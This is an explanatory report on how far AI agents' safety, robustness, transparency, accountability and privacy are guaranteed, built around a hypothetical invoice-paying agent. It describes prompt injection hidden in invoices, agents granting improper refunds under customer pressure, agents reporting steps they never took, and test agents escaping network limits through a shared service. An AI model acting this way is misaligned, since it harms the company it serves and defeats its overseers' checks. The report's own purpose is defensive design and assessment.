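# Trustworthiness properties of AI agents: which are guaranteed, and by what

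## AI agents, five properties and what counts as a guarantee

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained to produce text) chooses an action, has other software carry it out, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. When developers build and compare agents, they look mainly at how many tasks the agents complete. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account also needs to know, among other things, what the agent is unable to do and how anyone would find out if it went wrong.

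### How an agent works

The model only produces text. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads (its context), carries out the model's requests and stores the agent's memory. A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside itself, such as read a file or make a payment. The agent's environment is everything its tools can reach, such as mailboxes and the bank. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's cycle as observe, reason, act and update. The agent takes in the state of its environment, the model works out a next step, the harness executes it, and the result goes into memory for the next round. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition ends the run. Errors can accumulate from round to round, and some actions are irreversible.

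A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent handles 1,000 supplier emails a month and has five tools: read email, look up order, look up supplier, pay, and send email. It may pay up to 2,000 euros without approval. In one email, a supplier asks for 1,450 euros for printer parts. The model requests the email, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the context. The model then requests the order, finds that the amounts match, requests the supplier's record, compares the bank account with the one on the invoice, and requests the payment. Once the payment tool reports success, the model requests a confirmation email to the supplier. The agent makes these five tool calls with no person watching. If every email led to one payment of 2,000 euros, the agent would pay out two million euros a month without approval.

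An agent's trace is the ordered record of what it read, requested and did in one run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a trace can end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, so a score from one harness may not carry over to another.

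### What a task score leaves out

Most benchmarks for agents score the outcome, not the trace. In τ-bench, one of the best known, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent must query and change a database while following a written policy, and its score depends mainly on whether the agent reached the right end state.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) regraded τ-bench runs by three models. They counted a success only if the agent had also obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the reported successes failed at least one of these conditions. On the shop tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 0.79 to 0.58. On the same tasks, Mistral-Large-3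 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 under the original grading but lost by 0.16 to 0.27 under the stricter one.

These percentages come from a judge that was also a language model, GPT-5. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and upheld about 94 to 95% of them, but this check could not find cases the judge missed. A misquoted rule also counts the same as a forbidden refund, so the percentages do not measure how often agents take harmful actions. Newer models may well do better, but a score based only on the end state would not show whether they do.

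A failing score can also hide differences between agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and found some that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They note that an agent scores zero on web benchmarks whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's card details while trying. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compared two models with roughly equal scores, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade, though the comparison rests on only 13 tasks.

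*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as an existential claim, that at least one run reaches the goal, and reliability as a universal claim, that every action in the run that took place was admissible. An invoice agent that pays the right supplier after reading the payroll files has shown capability, but the run was not reliable in this sense because reading those files was inadmissible.

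A test can forbid certain steps without prescribing the agent's whole route. A rule against paying any account missing from the supplier record leaves the agent free to do everything else in any order. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. This is a reasonable argument for grading outcomes. In one airline task, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better, though the airline may have wanted such a loophole closed. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent requires an identity check and caps the refund at 100 dollars.

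### Five properties

Al-Refai and colleagues organise trustworthiness under five headings, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Property | Meaning | One way the invoice agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The agent's actions stay within operational, legal and procedural limits | It pays an invoice for goods that nobody ordered |
| Robustness | The agent keeps behaving acceptably under faults, unusual inputs and attack | The payment tool times out, the agent tries again, and the supplier receives the money twice |
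| Transparency | People can inspect what the agent did and why, and can test the explanation | Its summary mentions a match with an order that it never looked up |
| Accountability | People can reconstruct each action and assign it to someone responsible | A payment turns out wrong, and no record shows who authorised the agent to make it |
| Privacy | Personal and confidential data reach only those entitled to them | It sends one supplier the bank details of another |

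*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides trustworthiness differently. It keeps safety and robustness and adds reliability, social-ethical alignment and operational integrity. It places audit trails under operational integrity and the protection of third parties' data under social-ethical alignment. It also covers fairness, which the table does not. An invoice agent that queried small suppliers' bills more often than large ones' could pass all five tests in the table.

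Both groups of researchers treat trustworthiness as a property of the deployed system, including its tools, its permissions and the people who oversee it. Whether the invoice agent is safe therefore cannot be determined from a provider's test results for the model alone. The same model would pose much less risk if it could only read the accounts.

### Some terms from computer security

Untrusted content is text the agent reads that someone other than its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) may have written. All 1,000 monthly emails are untrusted content. Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions that someone has hidden in untrusted content, such as an instruction to use a new bank account, printed in white type on an invoice. A policy is a written rule that defines which actions or data flows are allowed and is precise enough for software to check.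 A reference monitor is a component that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, leaves the model outside the trusted computing base and makes no assumption about its behaviour. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's protections should hold when someone has manipulated its model, just as an operating system should stay secure when a user falls for a phishing email. This standard is demanding, but a guarantee that meets it survives a change of model. However, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges, enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what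 people wanted.

### Five possible findings

For any claim about an agent, an assessor can arrive at one of five findings: proved, enforced, measured, delegated or unaddressed.

A property is proved when a mathematical proof shows that it holds in a stated model of the system, under stated assumptions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for agents that hand work to one another, presents a theorem that the two actions in a prohibited pair never both occur in the same session. The design assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the components that decide, enforce and log, cannot forge signatures, and cannot operate across sessions. The last assumption matters if, for example, the company prohibits the pair "pay a supplier" and "email an address outside the supplier register", but the harness opens a new session for each incoming email. The theorem would then not rule out a payment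 in one session and a leak by email in the next.

A property is enforced when a deterministic mechanism outside the model secures it, which requires no theorem. The property holds only as long as the mechanism works and nothing can bypass it. If the payment service rejects every payment above 2,000 euros that lacks an approval code, no wording in an email can get such a payment through, although a bug or a second route to the bank might. *Right to History* (2026) presents a kernel (a small core program) that checks and records what agents do. The paper treats the agent as completely untrusted, but it explicitly assumes that the kernel's code implements the design correctly and leaves machine-checked verification for future work. Proof is not automatically better than enforcement, because a theorem about a diagram may be less useful to the company than a plain check in the service that moves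 the money.

A finding is measured when its only support is a rate of success or failure observed in tests. Qi and colleagues tested one agent on 24 scenarios, repaired the weaknesses they found, and cut its violation rate from 16.7% to 4.2%, which is consistent with a drop from four violations to one. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real work, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, given one violation in 24, would run from about 0.1% to 21%. The tools used to measure agents can also be faulty. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces three errors to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers reproduced them and added disclosures. It also reports that a correct, publicly announced repair to the grading of τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

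A product's description can make a measured property sound enforced. Tripathi and colleagues built a runtime that checks agents' actions against composed policies. In their evaluation, it intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, so roughly one violation in nineteen went ahead. Whatever the reason for those misses, an assessor who has only that figure should record the claim as measured rather than enforced.

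An agent's makers often leave a property to the deployment environment, the customer or a human supervisor, in which case the property is delegated. Al-Refai and colleagues find this in ReAct, a widely copied design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, where safety limits usually come from the tools and the agent itself enforces none. Delegation can be sound, since the company's bank may apply a daily limit more dependably than any agent vendor would. Classifying a property as delegated only shows the assessor where to look next, and it assumes that whoever is responsible knows about the task and does it. If the vendor relies on the bank's limit but the company never switched it on, the property is unaddressed, meaning that no component or person handles it.

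It is hard to tell from outside which properties a developer has left unaddressed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. Some of the missing safeguards surely exist, since a developer can test a product without publishing the results. But a buyer cannot rely on an undisclosed safeguard, so it is sensible to ask the developer about it and to treat the property as unaddressed until they answer.

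### Four questions

Al-Refai and colleagues ask of each property which threat is relevant, which mechanisms deal with it and what evidence supports the claim. The examples above suggest separating out the assumptions, because that is where otherwise good guarantees tend to give way. That makes four questions:

1. What exactly is claimed?
2. Which component secures it?
3. On what assumptions?
4. On what evidence?

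The claim that the invoice agent never pays more than 2,000 euros without approval could refer to a single payment, an invoice or a supplier's total for the day. An agent that pays a 5,700-euro invoice in three payments of 1,900 euros stays within a limit on single payments but defeats its purpose. If the company chooses that reading anyway, the component responsible for the guarantee is the check inside the payment service. The assumptions are that the agent has no other way to move money and that approval codes come from a person, never from the text of an email. As evidence, the company could offer the code of the check, a list of every credential the agent holds, and the results of attempts to get a larger payment through. With that evidence, the finding is "enforced".

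The claim "The agent pays only genuine invoices" gets a different finding, "measured", although it concerns the same property of the same agent. No component outside the model can tell a genuine invoice from a good forgery that cites a real order number. The claim therefore depends on the model's judgement, the error rate found in testing, and the assumption that next month's forgeries will resemble those in the test set.

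## List what the architecture and the product provide by default

The 2,000-euro limit on the invoice agent held because the payment service checked every payment, with no help from the agent's own design. Before testing anything, an assessor can therefore list which protections an agent already has and which somebody still has to add. Some protections come with the architecture, which is how a design arranges reasoning, memory and tool calls, and others come with the product that a company buys or builds on.

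Al-Refai and colleagues sort current architectures into nine classes and rate each class on the five properties. The classes overlap, so an invoice agent that combines a ReAct loop, a reasoning model, tool calls and a production framework belongs to four of them.

### Loops, reflection and search

In each round of a ReAct loop, the model writes down its reasoning before calling a tool, so a developer investigating a wrong payment can find the round where the mistake began. Looking up the real order also corrects some of the model's wrong guesses. But the loop enforces no limits. An agent that misreads the order number in the first round will spend the remaining rounds checking the wrong order. Whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the choice is a question of transparency.

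A variant called ReST meets ReAct refines the agent's behaviour using its own past runs and an automated evaluator. This can make runs more consistent, but if the evaluator is also a language model, its errors may become part of the agent's behaviour.

Reflexion adds a memory of failures. After an unsuccessful attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the harness puts it into the context of the next attempt. If the bank rejects a payment because the account number is a digit short, the model might write that it should check the length first. Such notes can raise the success rate over repeated attempts, and they give a reviewer more to read. But the model's diagnosis may be wrong, and nothing in the design verifies it independently. A mistaken note that the supplier register is out of date and that the agent should trust the invoice would make the agent more dangerous. The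 model also writes notes only after visible failures, so it would write none if a payment to a fraudster's account went through.

Tree-of-Thoughts replaces a single line of reasoning with a search. The model proposes several possible next steps, an evaluator scores them, and the system drops the weak ones, extends the others and backtracks when a path fails. This helps with tasks that need planning, and a reviewer can inspect the rejected paths. The result depends heavily on the evaluator, since an inaccurate score can remove the right path early. Some versions use a learned scoring model, which is harder to inspect than written reasoning. Backtracking only revises the reasoning, so an agent that moves money cannot use it to reverse a payment.

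Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, do much of this deliberation internally before they answer. They check their own work and change course without a separate search program. Al-Refai and colleagues rate these models High for robustness but only Medium for transparency, because the most important steps may be hidden or only partly visible. A company that upgrades its invoice agent to a reasoning model may get fewer errors but find the remaining ones harder to explain.

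### Several agents and the protocols between them

A multi-agent system divides work among several agents. One agent might read an invoice, a second check it against the order, and a third pay it. The main attraction of this design is that the second agent can catch the first one's mistakes.

The division also makes safety a property of the group. The paying agent may act reasonably on an "approved" message from the checker, even if the checker approved the invoice based on a wrong summary from the reader. It is then hard to tell which agent caused the bad payment. Al-Refai and colleagues describe two further failures. In role drift, an agent gradually departs from its assigned job over a long exchange. In hallucinated coordination, an agent reports a step that never happened, such as a register lookup the checker did not make.

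Developers can add a supervising agent or require several agents to agree before the system acts. Both measures help against a single faulty agent, but the system's trustworthiness then depends on the supervisor or the voting rule. Voting adds little if all the agents run on the same model and misread a forged invoice in the same way.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) standardises messages between agents. A structured format removes some of the ambiguity of ordinary language and makes logging easier, but it doesn't constrain the content of a message, so a correctly formatted payment request can still name a fraudster's account. Researchers are also exploring agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. These could carry more information, but an auditor could not read them.

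### Tools, frameworks and separate execution

Tools let an agent base its work on facts from outside the model, and each call can be logged. They also make mistakes more harmful. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) contrasts an attack on a chatbot, which produces offensive text, with an attack on an agent that can run system commands, which may give the attacker control of the whole machine. It also equates any untrusted text that an agent reads with executable code. That is too strong for the invoice agent, which has five tools and no way to run commands. An injected instruction can only make the agent use those tools, although they include making payments and sending email.

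Some research improves the testing of tool use but does not prevent failures. ToolGym, for example, gives agents long tasks and makes some of the tools fail partway through. A developer can learn from the results that an agent handles timeouts badly, but still has to fix the problem.

Production frameworks such as LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI are software packages that a company can use to build a harness. They offer tracing, monitoring, workflow control, sandboxing, testing and points where a person can step in. Al-Refai and colleagues call these engineering controls rather than formal guarantees. An engineering control can still be enforced in the sense used here, as when a workflow prevents the payment tool from running until a person has entered a code. For an assessor, the distinction matters less than whether the company has built such a step, because a framework that supports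 approvals does not necessarily require them.

The ninth class separates reasoning from execution. The model proposes an action, and a component outside the model decides whether to allow it. The design treats the model as untrusted, so a successful prompt injection changes what the model proposes but not what it is permitted to do. This design costs more to build and can hinder open-ended work.

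### What the ratings are worth

The table gives the survey's ratings without its lists of example systems, strengths and weaknesses.

| Architecture class | Safety | Robustness | Transparency | Accountability | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-acting (ReAct) | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Self-reflection (Reflexion) | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Search (Tree-of-Thoughts) | Low | Medium–High | Medium–High | Low | Low |
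| Reasoning models | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low–Medium |
| Multi-agent systems | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Communication between agents | Low–Medium | Medium | Low–Medium | Low | Low–Medium |
| Tool-using agents | Low–Medium | Medium–High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Production frameworks | Medium | Medium–High | High | Medium–High | Medium |
| Separate execution | High | High | Medium | High | High |

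Outside the last two rows, no class scores above Medium for safety, accountability or privacy. Al-Refai and colleagues say this is because these properties need things such as enforceable constraints, independent verification and durable records, which a better reasoning method does not provide.

They also conclude that transparency is the most consistently supported property, but their table only partly confirms this. Transparency has three High ratings, the most of any property, but it drops to Low–Medium for communication between agents, while robustness never falls below Medium.

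All these ratings are the researchers' qualitative judgements. The table defines Low as limited or mostly implicit support, Medium as partial support, and High as "explicit and recurring architectural support". It gives no scoring procedure, so another team could reasonably reach different ratings. A High is also compatible with several of the five findings, because it could describe a mechanism that enforces a rule or a feature that the customer has to switch on. The table also gives no method for combining rows. An assessor of the invoice agent would need one, because the agent gets Low for safety from the ReAct row and Medium from the framework row.

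The four Highs for separate execution are the ones a buyer would most like to rely on. The survey cites four works for this class, and all of them are Google's own pages about its managed agents, a service in which Google hosts the harness and the customer supplies instructions and tools:

- Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* describes an isolated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) for each agent. The customer configures which data the sandbox contains and which network addresses it can reach.
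- Google's *Building Managed Agents* is a how-to guide. In one of its examples, the developer limits a bug-fixing agent to two websites, but such limits are optional.
- Google Cloud's *Interact with agents* explains how to call an agent and which permissions the customer has to grant for certain tools.
- Osmani and Blount (2026), in *What Google I/O '26 means for developing agents on Google Cloud*, announce the service. They call the sandbox secure by design and list full integration with the platform's governance and security features as "coming soon". The post dates from May, so this may have changed.

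Product documentation and a launch post can show that a feature exists. They are weak evidence that it withstands an attack, and a vendor is not a neutral judge of its own product.

The defaults are also looser than a High rating suggests. In Google's Gemini API version, the sandbox has unrestricted outbound network access until the developer limits it. In the cloud version, the agent's default tools include a command line and the ability to delete files, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. A caller can also replace an agent's stored instructions and tool list for a single run, according to *Building Managed Agents*. A payment rule that exists only in those instructions would therefore not constrain anyone who can make such a call.

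Google lets a proxy outside the sandbox add credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a password without seeing it. But Google warns that the agent may use any credential it has access to. An invoice agent in this sandbox could not steal the company's bank credential but could still use it to pay the wrong supplier. Preventing that requires a check on the payment itself. Google's *Agents Overview* describes the service as a public preview and tells customers to review an agent's actions before relying on them in sensitive work.

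So the survey's "High" rating fits the idea of separation better than it fits the product cited. CaMeL, a research design that belongs under robustness to attack, and the kernel in *Right to History* both follow the idea more closely. Readers can learn little about an agent from the rating without knowing where its separating component sits and which actions that component checks.

### What vendors document

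*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, led by Leon Staufer, covers finished products. Its researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, from the company's legal form to how a user stops a run. They relied on public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

An empty field in the Index means that the researchers found no public information. They recorded a confirmed absence separately, as "None" rather than "None found". Across all products, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty. The share was highest for the 13 enterprise platforms, at 66%, compared with 60% for the five browser agents and 44% for the 12 chat products. Only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had information in all eight safety fields, while two other products had it in just one.

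Some individual counts are more useful to a buyer than the total:

| What the researchers looked for | Number of agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| No documented guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| No disclosed results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
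| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |

The other 21 agents may still run in a sandbox, since a vendor may not disclose its isolation for fear of helping attackers. A documented sandbox may also have flaws, and the researchers did not try to break any, so even a filled field is only a claim for the buyer to check.

The small counts are approximate. The Index's findings list four agents with a dedicated system card (a published safety report), but one of its case studies describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two. According to its *Further Details*, the Index is a snapshot as of 31 December 2025, with corrections continuing. A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared yet. Vendors have released many products and updates since the snapshot, so the Index is a better guide to what vendors tend to leave out than to what a given product does today.

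### Who controls which part

In the Index, consumer products tend to come with protections built in, whereas platforms for building agents leave many of them to the customer. Poor documentation is unlikely to explain this difference. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offer guardrails as optional modules. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe ways to set up guardrails but document no sandboxing or containment.

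In HubSpot's Breeze, a typical case, a business creates an agent by filling in templates. Breeze requires approval for the agent's actions unless the business changes the setting, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a database entry changes, can run without approval. HubSpot has compliance certificates and has commissioned a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Such certificates mainly concern how a company protects data, so a buyer could not learn from them how often an agent pays a forged invoice.

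For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls both the model and the harness, and the product asks the user before sensitive steps such as a checkout. For Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer decides what the agent does and which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. The Index suggests that these gaps in knowledge can lead to sturdier designs. That could happen if each side assumes the worst about the other and adds its own checks, but each side might just as easily leave the checking to the other.

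Model developers influence many products besides their own. Almost all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine let the customer choose among providers. A change that makes one of these models more likely to follow instructions in emails could therefore weaken many products at once. The concentration also helps evaluators, who need to study only a handful of models.

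### An inventory for the invoice agent

The opinion column *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (Alglave, 2026) proposes questions that make a good starting point for an inventory: what the system may see or do, how far it can delegate, what is checked before an action, who is answerable, and whether the user can challenge or stop the system. Alglave also distinguishes bounded agents, whose tools, view of the data and stopping conditions are fixed in advance, from agents that can extend their own remit under stated rules. An invoice agent doesn't need to extend its remit, so the company should build a bounded one. Alglave considers even a bounded agent hard to build today, because language models can disregard their instructions. The harness and the tools therefore have to enforce the bounds.

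Suppose that the company has built the agent on an ordinary framework, with a rented model and with tracing switched on. It has written the five tools itself and put its payment rules into the model's instructions. It has not yet tested anything or added any checks. The inventory might then look like this:

| Question | What exists so far | Who controls it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of action can the agent take? | The harness carries out only the five tools | Company | Enforced |
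| Can it pay more than 2,000 euros without approval? | The framework sets no limit; the payment service offers one | Company and payment service | Delegated |
| Does the money go to the registered account? | An instruction tells the model to compare the accounts | Model developer and company | Unaddressed until someone tests it, then measured |
| Can it pay the same invoice twice? | The payment tool accepts repeated requests | Company | Unaddressed |
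| Can hidden instructions in an email steer it? | The model's training offers some resistance | Model developer | Measured, if the developer publishes results |
| Can it email one supplier's bank details to another? | The email tool accepts any text and any address | Company | Unaddressed |
| Can someone reconstruct its tool calls? | The harness records each call | Framework vendor and company | Enforced, unless someone can alter the record |
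| Who authorised a given payment? | The trace shows the request but names no person | Company | Unaddressed |
| Can someone stop it? | An administrator can shut down the harness | Company | Delegated |

The company controls most of the unaddressed items and could settle several of them with ordinary software, without a better model. The payment tool could reject a second payment for the same invoice number. It could also take a supplier number instead of an account number and look up the account in the register itself. This lookup would turn the third row from something the company hopes the model will do into a rule the software enforces, provided that the agent cannot edit the register.

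The property in the first row holds only while all five tools remain narrow. If a developer later adds a tool that runs arbitrary code, perhaps to read an awkward file format, the agent may be able to do anything the code's permissions allow. The property in the fifth row may also change when the model developer releases a new version, because test results for one version may not hold for the next. The inventory should therefore record the versions of the model, framework and tools it describes, and the company should revise it when any of them changes.

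## Safety: write rules for actions and enforce them before each tool call

The company can close several gaps in the invoice agent's inventory by writing payment rules and having software check them before any money moves. This works for only some kinds of rule, depending on what a violation looks like in a trace.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor that has access to the trace so far and the next proposed action can enforce the rule "The agent never pays an account outside the supplier register" by blocking any payment that would break it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a particular step and nothing that happens later can undo it. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that only watches a run and stops it can enforce only safety properties.

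"The agent eventually pays every genuine invoice" is a liveness property. A monitor can never establish that the agent has violated it, because the agent might still pay later. Blocking every tool call would satisfy every "never" rule, but no invoices would be paid. A 30-day deadline makes the failure detectable, since an invoice still unpaid on day 31 breaks the rule. But the monitor cannot prevent this violation, because it can block actions but cannot stop time from passing.

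Tripathi and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Their runtime tracks how much an agent has spent. Once the cost is substantial and no result has been saved, it permits only steps that lead to a draft, a checkpoint or another usable output. The invoice harness could do something similar by moving an invoice to a clerk's queue after 20 tool calls without a payment. This wouldn't guarantee that the supplier gets paid, but it would prevent invoices from being lost without anyone noticing.

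Some "never" rules depend on what the agent did earlier. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. The function returns a probability of violation or, in the simplest version, "allow" or "block". Ordinary access control usually leaves out the path. It can allow the invoice agent to read supplier records and send email, but it cannot forbid the agent to email what it learned from those records. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but a buyer can use its definition to assess a vendor's "policy engine" by asking which of the four inputs the engine receives.

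### Three rules for the invoice agent

Let pay(s, o, k, x) be a request to pay supplier s for order o by sending x euros to account k. The arrow means "only if".

```
Account:      pay(s, o, k, x)  ⇒  k = register(s)
Amount:       pay(s, o, k, x)  ⇒  x ≤ total(o)
Daily total:  pay(s, o, k, x)  ⇒  paid_today + x ≤ 20,000
```

The values on the right come from the company's own databases, never from the email. The daily limit would cap the agent's unapproved payments at 600,000 euros over 30 days, compared with the two million it could otherwise pay out.

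The table shows two runs on the invoice for printer parts. In both, the agent has already paid 12,000 euros that day. In the second, someone has hidden an instruction in the email to use a new account ending in 93.

| Step | Permitted trace | Blocked trace |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | Invoice for 1,450, account ending in 07 | Invoice for 1,450, hidden text gives account 93 |
| Look up order | Total 1,450 | Total 1,450 |
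| Look up supplier | Registered account 07 | Registered account 07 |
| Request payment | 1,450 to account 07 | 1,450 to account 93 |
| Account rule | 07 = 07, holds | 93 ≠ 07, fails |
| Amount rule | 1,450 ≤ 1,450, holds | 1,450 ≤ 1,450, holds |
| Daily rule | 13,450 ≤ 20,000, holds | 13,450 ≤ 20,000, holds |
| Result | The payment goes out | The monitor blocks it and returns an error |

In the blocked trace, the model followed the hidden instruction, but the account rule doesn't depend on the model detecting it. To enforce the daily rule, the monitor needs a record of the day's earlier payments. If the agent had already paid 19,000 euros that day, the same payment to account 07 would bring the total to 20,450 and the monitor would block it.

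### What the monitor itself must satisfy

James Anderson set out three requirements for a reference monitor in a 1972 study for the US Air Force: the system must invoke the monitor for every action, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these requirements as a checklist for agents.

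To ensure that the system always invokes the monitor, the company has to find every route to its money. If a colleague in accounts makes transfers on emailed instructions, the agent can also make payments through its email tool, which rules about pay() don't cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this kind of failure at OpenAI, where agents in internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the agents could use a shared service for installing software that could make outside requests on their behalf.

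Protection against tampering has to cover the rules and the data as well as the monitor's code. An agent that could edit the supplier register could make any account pass the account rule. Kaptein and colleagues also warn about guardrails that run inside the agent's process, because an agent that can write code could bypass them. The three rules are therefore safer in the payment service than in the harness, even though the invoice agent cannot write code today.

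A person can verify three comparisons in an afternoon, but nobody can verify a second language model that judges whether each payment "looks safe". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that such a judge has no precise statement of what it will allow, so there is nothing to prove, and that attackers can write text that misleads the judge as well as the agent. Adding a model may still be worthwhile, since it might notice an odd invoice that no rule anticipates, but an assessor should then record that part of the protection as measured rather than guaranteed.

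The same paper considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find a hole in whatever confines it, which the Hugging Face incident seems to support. It replies that the incident exposed incomplete mediation and excessive privileges, which designers can fix, and that people can inspect written rules and tighten them without losing earlier protections. This reply is convincing for an agent with five narrow tools, because a developer can list its routes to the bank. It is less convincing for agents that depend on large general-purpose services, where the paper concedes that a complete boundary is difficult to build.

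### FORGE: rules over the agent's history

FORGE is a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built for rules that depend on earlier events. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language of if-then statements that originated in database research. Given a finite list of facts, a Datalog policy of the kind FORGE uses always finishes and always yields the same answer, which suits a check that has to run before every action. The account rule could look like this, with ":-" meaning "if":

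```
Deny(a) :- Pay(a, s, k), not Registered(s, k).
```

While the agent runs, FORGE builds an event graph. Every message, tool call and tool result becomes a point in the graph, with an arrow to each later event that it may have influenced. When the agent requests an action, FORGE proceeds as follows:

1. It suspends the tool call and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every earlier event that may have influenced that message.
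3. It collects facts about the action, about the verified identity behind it and about the events in the graph.
4. The Datalog engine derives everything that follows from those facts and the policy.
5. If a denial follows, FORGE blocks the action and tells the agent why. If only a permission follows, it releases the action. If neither follows, it applies a default that the company has chosen.

The graph allows rules about influence, such as the paper's example of blocking an email to an outsider if both untrusted content and confidential data may have influenced it. The invoice agent could not work under that rule, because each confirmation it sends to a supplier comes after an untrusted email and a confidential supplier record. The company would need a finer rule, for instance one that restricts which fields a confirmation may contain. A rule can also use the graph to require that an action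 was approved in the same session, so that an old approval does not count. The daily limit is harder to express because Datalog has no built-in notion of time. The company would have to supply today's total as a fact or keep that rule in the payment service.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never executes, assuming that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and gives the engine accurate facts. FORGE hooks into the tool calls of several agent frameworks and into two common libraries for web requests, but code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. A tool that starts several tasks at once can also leave the graph incomplete when the check runs. Palumbo and colleagues call the guarantee formal, but this report classifies it as enforced rather than proved, because their argument covers the design and assumes that the code is correct and the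 hooks catch every relevant action.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that the agent reads. Their agent ran on GPT-4o and already had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results. Adding FORGE with their own policy cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Excluding attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the rate was 0.2%, and the remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The policy also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

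On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, by contrast, enforcement raised average success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. A plausible reason is that an agent that learns why FORGE blocked a request can often correct it. The benchmark also gives the researchers hundreds of lines of policy to translate, and few companies have written down their payment rules so thoroughly. The median check took less than a millisecond, so speed is unlikely to put a buyer off.

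### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler rules but has a language model write them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to handle this morning's email from the printer supplier. The first policy might allow the agent only to read that email. Once the agent reads it, the model proposes to allow the two lookups and a payment. After the register returns account 07, the model proposes to restrict the payment to that account. Then a hidden instruction causes the model to propose that the policy also allow payment to account 93.

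Progent uses an SMT solver, rather than the model, to tell these proposals apart. The solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically, as with the restriction to account 07. Otherwise, the new policy needs approval first. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, which they call monotonic confinement.

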